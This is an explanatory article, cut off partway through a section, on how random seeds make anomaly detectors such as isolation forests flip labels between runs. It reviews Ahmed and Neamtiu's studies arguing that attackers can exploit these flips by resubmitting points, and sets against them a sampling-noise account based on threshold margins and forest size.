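# Retry attacks on anomaly detectors whose output varies between runs

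## How anomaly detectors label points, and where chance enters

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what most of a dataset looks like and then labels each point an inlier, which it accepts, or an outlier, which it flags. Banks use them to find fraudulent payments, hospitals to find abnormal readings, factories to find faults and network operators to find intrusions. Most detectors learn without labelled examples of fraud or intrusion. Many also use random numbers while they learn, so two copies of the same program can label the same point differently.

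Suppose a criminal sends a bank a fraudulent payment and the bank's detector flags it. That night the bank refits the detector to the same records, changing only the random numbers. In the morning the criminal sends an identical payment, and the detector accepts it. This change of label is called a flip. In a retry attack, an attacker submits the same malicious point until a detector accepts it.

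A point's label can easily flip between runs of ordinary software. A run here means fitting the detector afresh and then scoring the points, with nothing changed except the random numbers. In *Anomalous Anomaly Detection* (2022), Ahmed and Neamtiu ran one detector twice on readings from pregnancy and labour, and each run flagged some points that the other accepted. In *DEANOMALYZER* (2023), they repeated the exercise on an orthopaedic dataset, where two runs disagreed on 14 of 240 points. These were patient records with no attacker involved, but a detector handles a malicious point in the same way as any other.

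Both studies cover four detectors: the isolation forest, the local outlier factor, the one-class support vector machine and robust covariance. The detectors differ a good deal in how much randomness they use.

### Isolation forests

An unusual point is easy to cut off from the rest of the data. The isolation forest turns that observation into a score by cutting the data at random, over and over, and counting how many cuts each point survives before it stands alone. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, set out the standard procedure:

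1. Draw a random subsample of the data. The usual size is 256 points.
2. Pick one feature (a column of the data) at random, then pick a split value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the subsample. Points below the value go to one side, the rest to the other.
3. Repeat step 2 on each side, and on each side of those, until every point is alone, the points left together are identical, or the tree reaches a maximum depth.
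4. Go back to step 1 and grow another tree, until there are $T$ trees. The usual number is 100.

The path length $h_k(x)$ is the number of splits that the point $x$ passes on its way down tree $k$. The forest averages it over all the trees and converts the average into a score:

$$\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} h_k(x), \qquad s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}.$$

Here $n$ is the size of the subsample, and $c(n)$ is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree of $n$ points, which serves as the typical path length:

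$$c(n) = 2H_{n-1} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}, \qquad H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m.$$

For 256 points, $c(n)$ is about 10.25, and a point whose mean path length equals $c(n)$ scores 0.5. The score moves towards 1 as the mean path gets shorter and towards 0 as it gets longer.

A small difference between forests can explain the bank's two results. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5. The detector flags the payment if its mean path is 10.15 in the first forest, which gives a score of 0.503, but lets it through if the mean path is 10.35 in the second, which gives 0.497. Over 100 trees, the totals are 1,015 and 1,035 splits, a difference of 20.

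The documentation for *IsolationForest* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python toolkit, gives the maximum tree depth as $\log_2 n$ rounded up, which is 8 for a subsample of 256. Where several points still share a branch at that depth, the program adds the average path length of a tree with that many points. A mean path of 10.15 therefore combines the splits actually counted with an estimate of the splits that were not made. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) explains that trees stop early because only points of below-average depth can be outliers, so there is little to gain from growing the deep parts in full.

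The number of splits a tree needs to isolate a point depends partly on chance. Suppose each tree is grown with no depth limit on all four of the points 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line. There is only one feature, so the split value is the only random choice. The first split falls between 0 and 10, and in 80% of trees it lands between 2 and 10, which isolates the point at 10 immediately. That point needs two splits in 19% of trees and three in 1%. Its average path length over very many trees settles at 1.21.

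For data with one feature there is an exact formula for that long-run average. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) derives a closed form by treating the growth of a tree as a random walk. The state of the walk is the pair of outermost points that still share a branch with $x$, and the walk ends when $x$ has the branch to itself. When the tree uses all $n$ points and has no depth limit, the formula that Szalai and Horváth give for the expected path length of $x$ is a sum over the $n-1$ gaps between neighbouring points on the line:

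$$\sum_{g=1}^{n-1} \frac{w_g}{D_g(x)}.$$

Here $w_g$ is the width of gap $g$, and $D_g(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the far end of that gap. For the point at 10, the terms are 0.10, 0.11 and 1, which sum to the 1.21 above. For the point at 1, they are 1, 1 and 0.89, which sum to 2.89. Since $c(4)$ is 2.17, the scores are 0.68 and 0.40, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates them.

The formula contains no random numbers. A forest with infinitely many trees would give each point a fixed score, and a forest of 100 trees estimates that score. With more than one feature, nobody has an exact formula, because the expected path length then depends on how all the points are arranged, and each split can change which features can still be split. The long-run average still exists, and *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* includes a proposition that the forest's average depth concentrates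 around its expected value.

An isolation forest chooses its subsamples, split features and split values at random. A tree on 256 points has at most 255 splits, so a forest of 100 trees makes up to 25,500, each with a randomly chosen feature and value. At scikit-learn's default settings, every tree uses all the points in a dataset of 256 or fewer. The orthopaedic dataset has 240, so the 14 disagreements came only from the random choice of features and split values.

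### Density, boundaries and ellipsoids

The local outlier factor uses no random numbers at all. It compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. For a point $p$, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours and measures a "reachability distance" to each neighbour $o$: either the actual distance from $p$ to $o$ or the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, whichever is larger. The local density of $p$, written $\mathrm{lrd}(p)$, is 1 divided by the average of these distances. The factor is then

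$$\mathrm{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ neighbours. A factor near 1 means that $p$ sits in surroundings about as dense as its neighbours do, while a factor of 2 means that the neighbours' surroundings are on average twice as dense. Everything here is distance and arithmetic. The interface of scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor*, which looks at 20 neighbours unless the user asks for another number, has no setting for a random seed because there is nothing to seed. Ahmed and Neamtiu got identical output from every repeated run of it, in all three toolkits they tried (scikit-learn, MATLAB and R).

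A one-class support vector machine, or one-class SVM, draws a boundary around the bulk of the data. It measures the similarity of two points with a function called a kernel, typically the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel implicitly maps the data into a space of many more dimensions, where a flat surface can separate most of the points from the origin. That surface corresponds to a curved boundary in the original space. The SVM labels points inside the boundary as inliers and those outside as outliers, and scores each point by its signed distance to the flat surface.

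A one-class SVM's output can vary between runs, depending on how the toolkit computes the kernel. scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* uses the libsvm library and, like the local outlier factor, has no seed setting, so the same data and settings produce the same boundary. Ahmed and Neamtiu found that the R package was equally repeatable but MATLAB's implementation was not.

MATLAB's results vary between runs because of a shortcut for large datasets. The exact method needs the similarity of every pair of points, so 100,000 points need a table with 10 billion entries. *R1SVM*, by Erfani, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, gives these memory and training time demands as the reason for growing interest in random projections. MathWorks' documentation for *ocsvm*, MATLAB's function for one-class SVMs, describes such a method, random feature expansion. The program draws a random basis and uses it to convert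 each point into $m$ new coordinates, then fits a flat boundary to the converted points. For $n$ points, this needs a table with only $n$ rows and $m$ columns.

The method works because the dot product of two converted points approximates their Gaussian kernel. MathWorks' guide to *incrementalOneClassSVM*, a sister function for streaming data, describes two ways of drawing the basis. Random Kitchen Sinks fills a matrix with random draws. Fastfood replaces that matrix with a structured one that takes less memory to store and less computation to multiply. The sister function uses Fastfood and, for data with 10 features, sets $m$ to 512 by default. An approximation from 512 random directions is close but not exact, and the next fit draws another 512, so the boundary shifts slightly.

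The kernel scale can be a second source of chance. If the user sets it to "auto", *ocsvm* estimates a suitable value from a random subsample, and MathWorks warns that the estimate can vary between calls.

Random feature expansion can account for the variation in Ahmed and Neamtiu's 2023 study, because the settings they adjusted, such as ContaminationFraction and BetaTolerance, are *ocsvm* settings. It is at best a likely explanation for the variation in the 2022 study, which lists release R2021a, because MathWorks did not introduce *ocsvm* until R2022b.

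Robust covariance fits an ellipsoid around the core of the data and measures how far outside it each point lies. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the ellipsoid and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix that gives its shape. Ordinary estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would let a few extreme points drag the ellipsoid towards themselves. The robust version looks for the subset of points, slightly more than half the data by default, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is to say the most compact core. There are far too many subsets to try them all. The FastMCD algorithm, which scikit-learn's *EllipticEnvelope* uses, starts from small random subsets, fits an ellipsoid to each, keeps the points closest to its centre, fits again, and continues until the core stops shrinking. It then takes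 the best core it has found.

Chance plays a narrower part here than in an isolation forest because the random numbers affect only where the search begins. Runs that reach the same core give identical results for every point, while a different core can change many distances at once.

### From score to label

To turn any of these scores into a label, the program compares it with a threshold, which is either a fixed cut-off or a quantile. For a quantile, the user estimates what share of the data is anomalous, often in a parameter called "contamination", and the program sets the threshold so that exactly that share of the training points is labelled anomalous. According to the toolkits' documentation, the current defaults include both kinds of threshold.

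| Detector and toolkit | Random numbers by default | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, scikit-learn | new for each fit | fixed score of 0.5 |
| Isolation forest, MATLAB | new for each fit | placed so that every training point is an inlier |
| Local outlier factor, scikit-learn | none | fixed factor of 1.5 |
| One-class SVM, scikit-learn | none | the fitted boundary, with at most half the training points outside |
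| One-class SVM, MATLAB | new for each fit | the highest training score |
| Robust covariance, scikit-learn | new for each fit | quantile, with 10% of training points as outliers |

scikit-learn reverses the sign of several scores, so its documentation gives the first cut-off as −0.5 and the third as −1.5. Defaults also change between versions. Before version 0.22, scikit-learn's isolation forest treated 10% of the points as outliers by default, so a result from an older installation may depend on that setting.

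If the threshold is fixed, a point's label can change between runs only if its own score crosses the threshold. If the threshold is a quantile of the training scores, and those scores depend on random numbers, the threshold can change too. For example, with 1,000 training points and an assumed 5% share of outliers, the threshold is about the 50th highest score. That score might be 0.60 in the first run and 0.62 in the second. A malicious point that scores 0.61 in both runs is then labelled an outlier in the first and an inlier in the second.

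The movement can also work the other way. If one forest happens to produce longer paths for everyone, all the scores fall, the quantile falls with them, and a point near the line may keep its label where a fixed cut-off would have changed it. What counts under a quantile is the point's rank. One consequence is that, ties aside, flips among the training points come in pairs, because the number of outliers is the same in every run and a point can leave the list only if another joins it. A demonstration in MathWorks' *Anomaly Detection with Isolation Forest* has this pattern. Two forests, fitted to measurements of 150 iris flowers with an assumed share of 5%, each flagged seven flowers, and five of the seven were the same. (The two forests also used different subsample sizes, so chance was not the only difference between them.)

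MATLAB's default is the extreme case of the quantile rule. It sets the assumed share of outliers to zero, so no training point is ever flagged, and an attacker whose point is already in the training data has no reason to retry. Ahmed and Neamtiu call this default questionable and note that it makes MATLAB's isolation forest repeatable merely because every run flags nothing. The setting makes more sense for new points, where the threshold is the highest score of any training point. That threshold also changes with each fit.

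Some differences in labels between toolkits also come from their thresholds rather than from chance. For the local outlier factor, the 2023 study reports a cut-off of 1 in R, 1.5 in scikit-learn and 2 in MATLAB. A point with a factor of 1.7 is an outlier in the first two and an inlier in the third. These labels don't change between runs, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the point to the same toolkit.

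### Fitting, scoring and seeds

Fitting builds the detector from data, and scoring applies the finished detector to a point. For all four detectors the random numbers belong to the fitting. Once a forest exists, its features and split values are stored, and scoring a point means following those stored splits down each tree. The same point takes the same path and gets the same score, whether the attacker submits it twice or a thousand times. Chance comes back only with a new fit. (A few detectors of other kinds do draw random numbers while scoring.)

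In the bank example, the overnight refit gave the criminal a second chance. If the bank had kept Monday's forest until Friday, it would have refused every attempt that week.

The toolkits have separate commands for building a forest and labeling points with it. In scikit-learn, these are *fit* and *predict*. Another command, *fit_predict*, does both, so a programmer who calls it on each new batch of data starts a new run every time, perhaps without meaning to. The *warm_start* option keeps the existing trees and adds more. In MATLAB, *iforest* builds a forest and *isanomaly* labels new points.

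Whether a detector reuses one fit or fits again tends to depend on the task. MathWorks' *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* distinguishes outlier detection, which looks for anomalies inside the training data, from novelty detection, which learns from clean data and then labels new points. A novelty detector can reuse one fit indefinitely. In outlier detection, the suspect point is part of the training data, so a program normally fits again for each new batch.

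Refitting a detector does not always change its random numbers. A computer's random numbers usually come from a generator that computes each one from the last, starting from a number called the seed. With the same seed, data, settings and software, the program builds the same detector. In scikit-learn, the seed setting is *random_state*. Its default for both the isolation forest and robust covariance is None, which leaves the seed unset, so a user who wants repeatable results supplies a whole number. In MATLAB, the user calls *rng* before fitting or passes *ocsvm* its own random number stream.

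Other toolkits fix the seed unless the user changes it. Weka, a Java toolkit, starts its *IsolationForest* from seed 1 by default. The R package in the two studies also reuses one seed, which is why it appeared deterministic in 2022. When Ahmed and Neamtiu varied that seed the following year, labels changed between runs on 43 of 54 datasets, though mostly by very little. The R forest is as random as any other isolation forest and repeats its output only while its seed is unchanged, unlike the local outlier factor, which has no random step.

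## The case that varying output is a security hole

When a program gives two answers to the same input, programmers usually treat it as a testing problem. Ahmed and Neamtiu, computer scientists at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, argue that in an anomaly detector it is also a security problem, because an attacker who dislikes one answer can submit the same input again. They made this argument in a 2024 paper, after treating the variation in their 2022 and 2023 papers as a fault that makes results hard to trust.

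### How often two runs disagree

For the 2022 study, Ahmed and Neamtiu gathered 73 public datasets with known anomalies, 22 from ODDS, a collection made for testing anomaly detectors, and 51 from OpenML, a general repository. The datasets ranged from 63 to 95,156 points, and anomalies typically made up about 7% of a dataset. They ran each of 11 combinations of detector and toolkit 30 times on each dataset.

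Comparing two runs requires a measure of how much they agree, which the usual measures of performance don't provide. Suppose that only the fourth of four points is a true anomaly. One run flags the second and fourth points, and another flags the third and fourth. Each run labels three of the four points correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, but the two runs disagree on half the points.

The adjusted Rand index exposes the difference by comparing how the two runs group the points. For every pair of points, one checks whether each run gives the two the same label. Let $N_{11}$ be the number of pairs that share a label in both runs, $N_{00}$ the number that have different labels in both, and $N_{10}$ and $N_{01}$ the numbers that share a label in the first run only and in the second run only. The index is

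$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{2\,(N_{00}N_{11} - N_{01}N_{10})}{(N_{00}+N_{01})(N_{01}+N_{11}) + (N_{00}+N_{10})(N_{10}+N_{11})}.$$

Four points make six pairs. In the example, $N_{11}$ is 0 and the other three counts are 2 each, so the index is −8/16, or −0.5. The index is 1 for identical runs and about 0 for runs that agree only as much as expected by chance.

Two quirks of the index affect how to read the results. It ignores which group is labelled "outliers", so two runs that disagreed about every label would score 1, although Ahmed and Neamtiu describe complete opposition as −1. It also gives a run that flags nothing a score of 0 against any run that flags something, even if the two differ on only one point in a thousand. The orthopaedic dataset probably shows the second quirk. MATLAB's robust covariance found anomalies there in only 8 of 30 runs, and the lowest index between two runs was 0.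 The detector's accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 87.5%, and the higher figure may well belong to a run that flagged nobody, because such a run is right about every normal patient.

Ahmed and Neamtiu counted a dataset as nondeterministic if any of the 435 pairs among its 30 runs had an index below 1, so one point labeled differently in a single run was enough. By this test, scikit-learn's isolation forest varied on 72 of the 73 datasets (98.6%) and MATLAB's on 71 (97.3%). Robust covariance varied on 59 datasets in scikit-learn (80.8%) but only 14 in MATLAB (19.2%), and MATLAB's one-class SVM varied on 58 (79.5%). The paper's abstract gives the range of these percentages as a share of runs, but the table behind it counts datasets. The other six combinations of detector and toolkit produced identical output on every run, including the R isolation forest, which used a fixed seed.

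Those shares measure how widespread the variation is, so a dataset with one point whose label changes between runs counts as much as a dataset with a hundred. The 2023 study gives a better idea of the size of the variation. Across its 54 datasets, Ahmed and Neamtiu report an average index between runs of 0.84 for MATLAB's isolation forest, 0.78 for scikit-learn's and 0.11 for MATLAB's one-class SVM. The two runs that disagreed on 14 of 240 orthopaedic patients had an index of 0.63. Runs with an index of 0.78 can therefore agree on the great majority of labels, while 0.11 means that two runs of the SVM flagged largely different points.

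A detector's performance can vary widely between runs, which is the more worrying result for anyone relying on it. On a dataset of wines, scikit-learn's isolation forest caught 70% of the true outliers in its best run and none in its worst. The worst run therefore missed every outlier that the best run caught, with the same data and settings. A bank that tested such a detector only once, and happened to get a good run, would badly overestimate it. The 2022 paper goes no further than the complaint that users cannot tell which run to believe.

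### An attacker who can only try again

In *Quantifying the Vulnerability of Anomaly Detection Implementations to Nondeterminism-based Attacks* (2024), Ahmed and Neamtiu examined how an attacker could exploit varying output. They ran 68,190 experiments on 55 datasets, using the same four detectors and three toolkits.

Their attacker is weak by the standards of the field. Research on attacks against machine learning usually assumes the attacker can influence the system or the input, for example by tampering with the model, adding carefully chosen noise to an image or adjusting an input a little at a time. This attacker can only resubmit the same malicious point, unchanged, and doesn't need to know which detector is in use or cause anything to happen on the defender's side. If an attack works under these conditions, almost anyone can carry it out.

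The definition of success compares two runs. Suppose the true status of every point is known. Let $TO_i$ be the true outliers in run $i$, meaning the malicious points that the detector correctly flags, and let $FI_j$ be the false inliers in a later run $j$, meaning the malicious points that it wrongly accepts. The attack succeeds if

$$TO_i \cap FI_j \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if at least one malicious point moves from the first set to the second. In the bank example, the fraudulent payment is a true outlier in the evening and a false inlier the next morning. Flips can also go against honest customers. A legitimate payment that the detector accepted in one run and flags in the next has moved from true inlier to false outlier, and Ahmed and Neamtiu count these moves separately.

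This condition suits some attackers better than others. A spammer with a thousand messages may be satisfied if any of them gets through, but a criminal with one payment needs the detector's result for that payment to flip, and the condition can hold even if it never does.

Ahmed and Neamtiu collect every point whose label changes at least once across a series of runs into a flippable set. If points $a$ and $b$ flip between the first and second runs and $c$ flips between the second and third, the flippable set is $\{a, b, c\}$. The flippable ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the dataset, and it cannot fall as runs are added.

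The other half of the argument is that attackers can easily retry. Ahmed and Neamtiu note that malicious bots already produce 25% to 30% of internet traffic, and they put a persistent attacker's rate at 10 to 10,000 attempts an hour. As evidence, they cite suggested limits of 20 logins an hour and 5 queries a second from Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from hostile traffic. An attacker who stays just below these limits can make nearly 20 login attempts or 18,000 queries an hour without raising an alarm.

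The login figure is well supported. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting best practices* includes it in the last of three example rules for a login page, which blocks an IP address for a day after 20 failed logins in an hour. The other two rules require visitors to prove they are human after 4 failures in a minute or 10 in ten minutes. An attacker who spaced attempts a little over three minutes apart would stay within all three limits and could make more than 400 attempts a day.

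The query figure of 18,000 an hour is less certain. It matches an example on Cloudflare's page that limits price lookups for a single product in an online shop to 50 requests in 10 seconds, counted across all visitors. That limit is meant to stop rivals from copying the catalogue and has little to do with resubmitting something that a detector has refused. A more relevant example on the page challenges any address that receives five refusals in three minutes, or about 100 an hour. But these refusal limits apply to each address separately, and an attacker with a network of hijacked computers has many addresses. Tens or hundreds of attempts an hour from each address is a safer estimate than 18,000, and making that many still takes an attacker little effort.

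The attacker also needs a newly fitted detector for each attempt. Ahmed and Neamtiu point out that server software has for decades started a new thread or process for each request, and that large companies now restart machines on purpose to check that their services survive. Netflix's Chaos Monkey is the best-known example, and Amazon, Etsy and Facebook have had similar programmes. If each new process fits the detector again, each request is checked by a detector fitted with new random numbers, but a new process can instead load a stored detector. Ahmed and Neamtiu call the basic version a restart attack, and they also study variants in which the defender switches to faster settings or to another toolkit.

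### Restarts at default settings

Their first illustration uses a medical dataset called fertility, with 100 points and nine features. They fitted scikit-learn's isolation forest with default settings, then fitted it again, and seven points changed label. A third run flipped two more points and a fourth flipped another four, for a total of 13 in three restarts. After 30 runs, 29 points had flipped at least once.

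Ahmed and Neamtiu explain such flips with a diagram in which two runs each sample five of twelve points and have only one point in common. This explanation fits larger datasets, but it cannot account for the 29 flips on the fertility dataset. That dataset has only 100 points and every tree uses all of them, so the flips must come from the random choice of features and split values.

The second illustration uses 30 runs on ionosphere, a dataset of 351 radar readings, and separates the flips that help an attacker from those that hurt legitimate users. The table shows three of the restarts.

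| Restart, ionosphere data | True outliers newly accepted | True inliers newly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 to run 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Run 2 to run 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Run 28 to run 29 (the worst) | 16 | 8 |

Outliers keep switching between flagged and accepted as the detector is restarted. Those that slip through in one run must often be flagged again in a later one, or the detector would soon have none left to lose. Over many restarts the switches in each direction roughly balance, so the detector catches about as many outliers on average as it did at the start. The variation therefore doesn't help someone who makes a single attempt, but it does help someone who can retry, because one acceptance is enough even if a later run would have flagged the same point. This is the core of the case for calling the variation a security hole, and it doesn't depend on the detector being bad on average.

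Ahmed and Neamtiu then repeated the experiment on all 55 datasets, with 50 runs on each. Only one dataset, the small analcatdata challenger, had no flips. On pc1, near the low end, 3.9% of the true outliers and 4.3% of the true inliers flipped at least once. The wine dataset was again the extreme case, with 70% of its outliers accepted in at least one of the 50 runs.

Even a single restart, rather than fifty, can let through outliers that the detector had caught. On the wine dataset, a typical restart lets through 23.6% of them. On wbc, a more ordinary case, it lets through 3.2% and newly flags 1.4% of the legitimate points. On 21 of the 55 datasets, it lets through more than 5% of the caught outliers. These figures are geometric means over 50 runs, which are never higher than the ordinary averages.

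Averaged over all the datasets, the detectors differ by a factor of more than a hundred:

| Detector and toolkit | True outliers newly accepted per restart | True inliers newly flagged per restart |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM, MATLAB | 17% | 13.8% |
| Isolation forest, scikit-learn | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Isolation forest, MATLAB | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Robust covariance, scikit-learn | 2% | 1.1% |
| Robust covariance, MATLAB | 0.1% | 0.2% |

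In 2022, MATLAB's one-class SVM varied on fewer datasets than the isolation forests, but here it flips about four times as many outliers per restart, which is consistent with its very low index in the 2023 study. A defender who looked only at the share of datasets affected would have ranked these detectors in the wrong order.

MATLAB's robust covariance is at the bottom of the table, with no flips on 42 of the 55 datasets. The 2022 results suggest that this is because it often finds no anomalies at all. On 54 of the 73 datasets in that study, it found none in at least one run, and usually in all 30. When a detector catches no outliers, a retry can't turn a catch into a miss, and the attacker doesn't need to retry.

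Ahmed and Neamtiu describe the settings in the row for MATLAB's isolation forest as defaults, but the toolkit's actual default flags no training points, so nothing could flip. They presumably raised the assumed share of outliers, as they did in 2022 when they used 5% for MATLAB's one-class SVM. That share affects how many points lie close enough to the threshold to flip.

Ahmed and Neamtiu stress that a higher percentage of malicious points than legitimate ones flip, but more legitimate points flip in total because they are far more common. On optdigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, a restart changed 31 outliers to inliers and 470 inliers to outliers. A company that refitted its detector for every request would probably first learn of the problem from customers whose ordinary payments went through one day and failed the next.

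Ahmed and Neamtiu identified all the points that flipped at any time in 50 runs, then counted the restarts needed for half of them to flip. Most datasets needed no more than seven, and the median for each detector and toolkit was between three and six. At the pace that Cloudflare's login rules allow, an attacker could make seven retries in less than half an hour, though the detector would have to be refitted before each one.

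The order of the runs makes a large difference. For the breast cancer dataset breastw, where 64 of 569 points were flippable, they compared a random order with the luckiest and unluckiest ones:

- In a random order, half of the flippable points had flipped within 6 runs, and the other half took 27 more.
- With the runs that had the most flips placed first, one restart was enough for half of the points and eight were enough for all of them.
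- With those runs placed last, eight restarts reached only 20% of the points, and it took 23 to reach half.

The random order is the realistic one because an attacker cannot sort the defender's runs. The other two orders only show how much luck could change the count. All three counts leave out the points that never flipped. Breastw had 505 of these, and an attacker holding one could have retried through every run in the experiment without success. The average of 4.4% is not the chance that any given malicious point has on each attempt, because it combines points that flip often, points that flip rarely and a large number that never flip.

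Ahmed and Neamtiu conclude that the attacks are highly likely to succeed. Their figures support this for an attacker who has many different malicious points and needs only one of them accepted. For an attacker with one point, success depends on which point it is. The study found that tuning the settings lowers the success rates considerably.

### Benchmark outliers and real attacks

The outliers in these experiments are wines, radar readings, handwritten digits and medical records, labelled as outliers because they belong to an unusual class. No one designed them to get past a detector, so the labels of real attacks could flip between runs more or less often. A careful fraudster makes a payment look as ordinary as possible, which pushes its score towards the threshold, where a small change between runs can alter the label. An attack that has to do something blatant, such as sending a million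 packets in a minute, may score so far above the threshold that no refit would label it normal.

Several of the highest flip rates also come from detectors that no one would deploy. The five datasets on which scikit-learn's isolation forest flipped most in 2024 included one of crashed climate simulations and one of livestock figures. In the 2022 study, the same detector was 27% to 40% accurate on the climate data and 22% to 36% accurate on the livestock data. Outliers made up at most 36% of any dataset in that study, so even if the detector missed every outlier in its best run on either dataset, it must have wrongly flagged at least 24% of all the points. A threshold that cuts so deeply into the normal data has many points on both sides of it, and a company that saw such results would change the settings before worrying about retries.

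Most of the datasets are much smaller than a bank's records, but the flips don't seem to be a small-data effect. Ahmed and Neamtiu found almost no correlation between the flip rate and the number of points, with coefficients between −0.13 and 0.1. For the number of features, the coefficients ran from −0.11 to 0.45. They also describe this as little correlation, though 0.45 is high enough to suggest that some detectors flip more on data with many features.

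The study's largest gap is that it includes no deployed system. For each run, Ahmed and Neamtiu refitted the detector on a fixed dataset that already contained the malicious points. They did not send traffic to a working intrusion detector or show that any product refits its detector between requests. They demonstrated that the labels flip, and they argued from general practice in data centres that an attacker could exploit this.

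### Work since 2024

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the attack experiments. Replicating them should not be difficult, since the datasets are public, the toolkits are widely available, and the tool from the 2023 study is on GitHub. The original work has continued at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where Ahmed lists a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering on checking unsupervised learning for nondeterminism. Its title concerns reliability rather than attacks. The paper uses SMT solving, in which a program searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions.

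Other researchers have measured how much detectors vary with the seed, usually to show that their accuracy figures are sound. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) compares methods on 47 datasets with five seeds each, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen inlier. When the training data included some outliers, average AUROC across the datasets varied between seeds by less than one percentage point for 14 of 18 methods, even though each seed also drew a new split of the data. The variation on individual datasets did not depend on their size, which matches what Ahmed and Neamtiu found for flips.

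Average AUROC can stay this steady even if individual decisions often flip between runs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. The bank's fraudulent payment can drop from just above the threshold to just below it while its rank hardly changes. Averaging over 47 datasets smooths out the remaining variation in AUROC.

*Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026), a particle physics study, comes closer to counting flips. It describes a neural network that ranks particle collisions by how improbable they are. The researchers trained it several times with different seeds and compared the most extreme 0.1% of events from each run. The lists overlapped by more than 88%. The paper treats this as proof that the results are robust, and they are robust enough for a physicist looking for a pattern across many events. But if a security team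 used the same list to decide what to block, up to 12% of the entries could change with each refit, which is higher than the average for isolation forests in the 2024 study.

How much a detector varies also depends heavily on the data and the method. In *Robust Isolation Forest using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method* (2025), the relative spread in a standard isolation forest's performance was about 65 times as large on a forest-cover dataset as on a dataset of web connections. In *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026), a neural network that learns to reconstruct healthy images was "highly unstable" across 30 seeds. Retries could be a concern for neural detectors as well as for the four in the 2024 study, but none of these papers reports how often a flagged point is accepted on another run.

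## The case that variation is sampling noise near the threshold

For an isolation forest, basic statistics gives a good estimate of how often a new run will accept a point that the detector normally flags. This kind of flip depends mostly on how close the point's score is to the threshold. Flips are common for points almost on the threshold, rare for points a little further away, and too unlikely to matter for the rest. On this view, a flip is a sampling error, like the error in an opinion poll, and a larger sample makes it less likely.

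### The margin and the number of trees

For given data and settings, the trees in a forest are independent of one another because each has its own random subsample and splits. A forest of 100 trees is a random sample of the trees the algorithm could build, and a new run draws another 100.

Let $\mu(x)$ be the average path length of the point $x$ over that whole supply, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of its path length from one tree to the next. The average over $T$ trees then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, and with 50 trees or more it should follow a normal distribution closely. If the threshold is a fixed score of 0.5, the forest accepts the point when this average is above $c(n)$. Suppose $\mu(x)$ is below $c(n)$, so that the point is an outlier in the long run. Its margin, measured here in splits rather than in score, is $m = c(n) - \mu(x)$, and its acceptance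 probability is

$$p(x) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Take the fraudulent payment again, with subsamples of 256 points, for which $c(n)$ is about 10.25. Suppose its long-run path length is 9.95, which gives a score of 0.510, and $\sigma$ is 2. With 100 trees, the average path length varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The margin between 9.95 and 10.25 is 0.3, or 1.5 standard deviations, so the payment passes in 6.7% of runs, about one in 15. With 50 trees it passes in 14% of runs, and with 500 trees in 0.04%, or one in 2,500. The table shows other margins.

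| Margin, in splits | 50 trees | 100 trees | 500 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 31% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 6.7% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.00003% | practically 0 |

A point exactly on the threshold has a 50% chance of being accepted however large the forest is, because a more precise average still lands above the threshold as often as below it. For other points, the number of trees needed to reduce the acceptance probability to a given level grows with the inverse square of the margin. Reducing it to 0.1% takes about 420 trees at a margin of 0.3, 3,800 at 0.1, and 42,000 at 0.03.

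The formula assumes a fixed threshold. A quantile threshold changes from run to run, as the point's average does, so $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ must be replaced by the standard deviation of the difference between the two.

Much of what Ahmed and Neamtiu found in their attack experiments fits this account. Differences in margin explain why some points flip every few runs and most never flip. Half of the flippable points flip within a handful of restarts because they have the smallest margins.

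The account also limits what a criminal can gain by retrying. A criminal whose payment gets through on the fifteenth attempt has overcome a margin of 0.3 splits. They could have closed the same gap by making the payment slightly more ordinary, perhaps by lowering the amount. Half of all runs would then have accepted it, and a little more adjustment would have made acceptance routine. If such a small change is enough to get the payment through, the bank's problem is where the threshold lies, and using the same random numbers in every run would not move it.

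This is a good argument against panic, but the attack remains a concern. Adjusting a payment takes some knowledge of what the detector measures, and the attacker in the 2024 study has none. Some attacks also lose their value if the attacker changes them. And a criminal who adjusts the payment but stops just short of the threshold produces the kind of point for which retries work best.

### The forest with infinitely many trees

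The average $\mu(x)$ is the path length in a forest with infinitely many trees, which has no sampling noise. For data on a line, the closed formula for this limit shows which points might flip in a forest of ordinary size.

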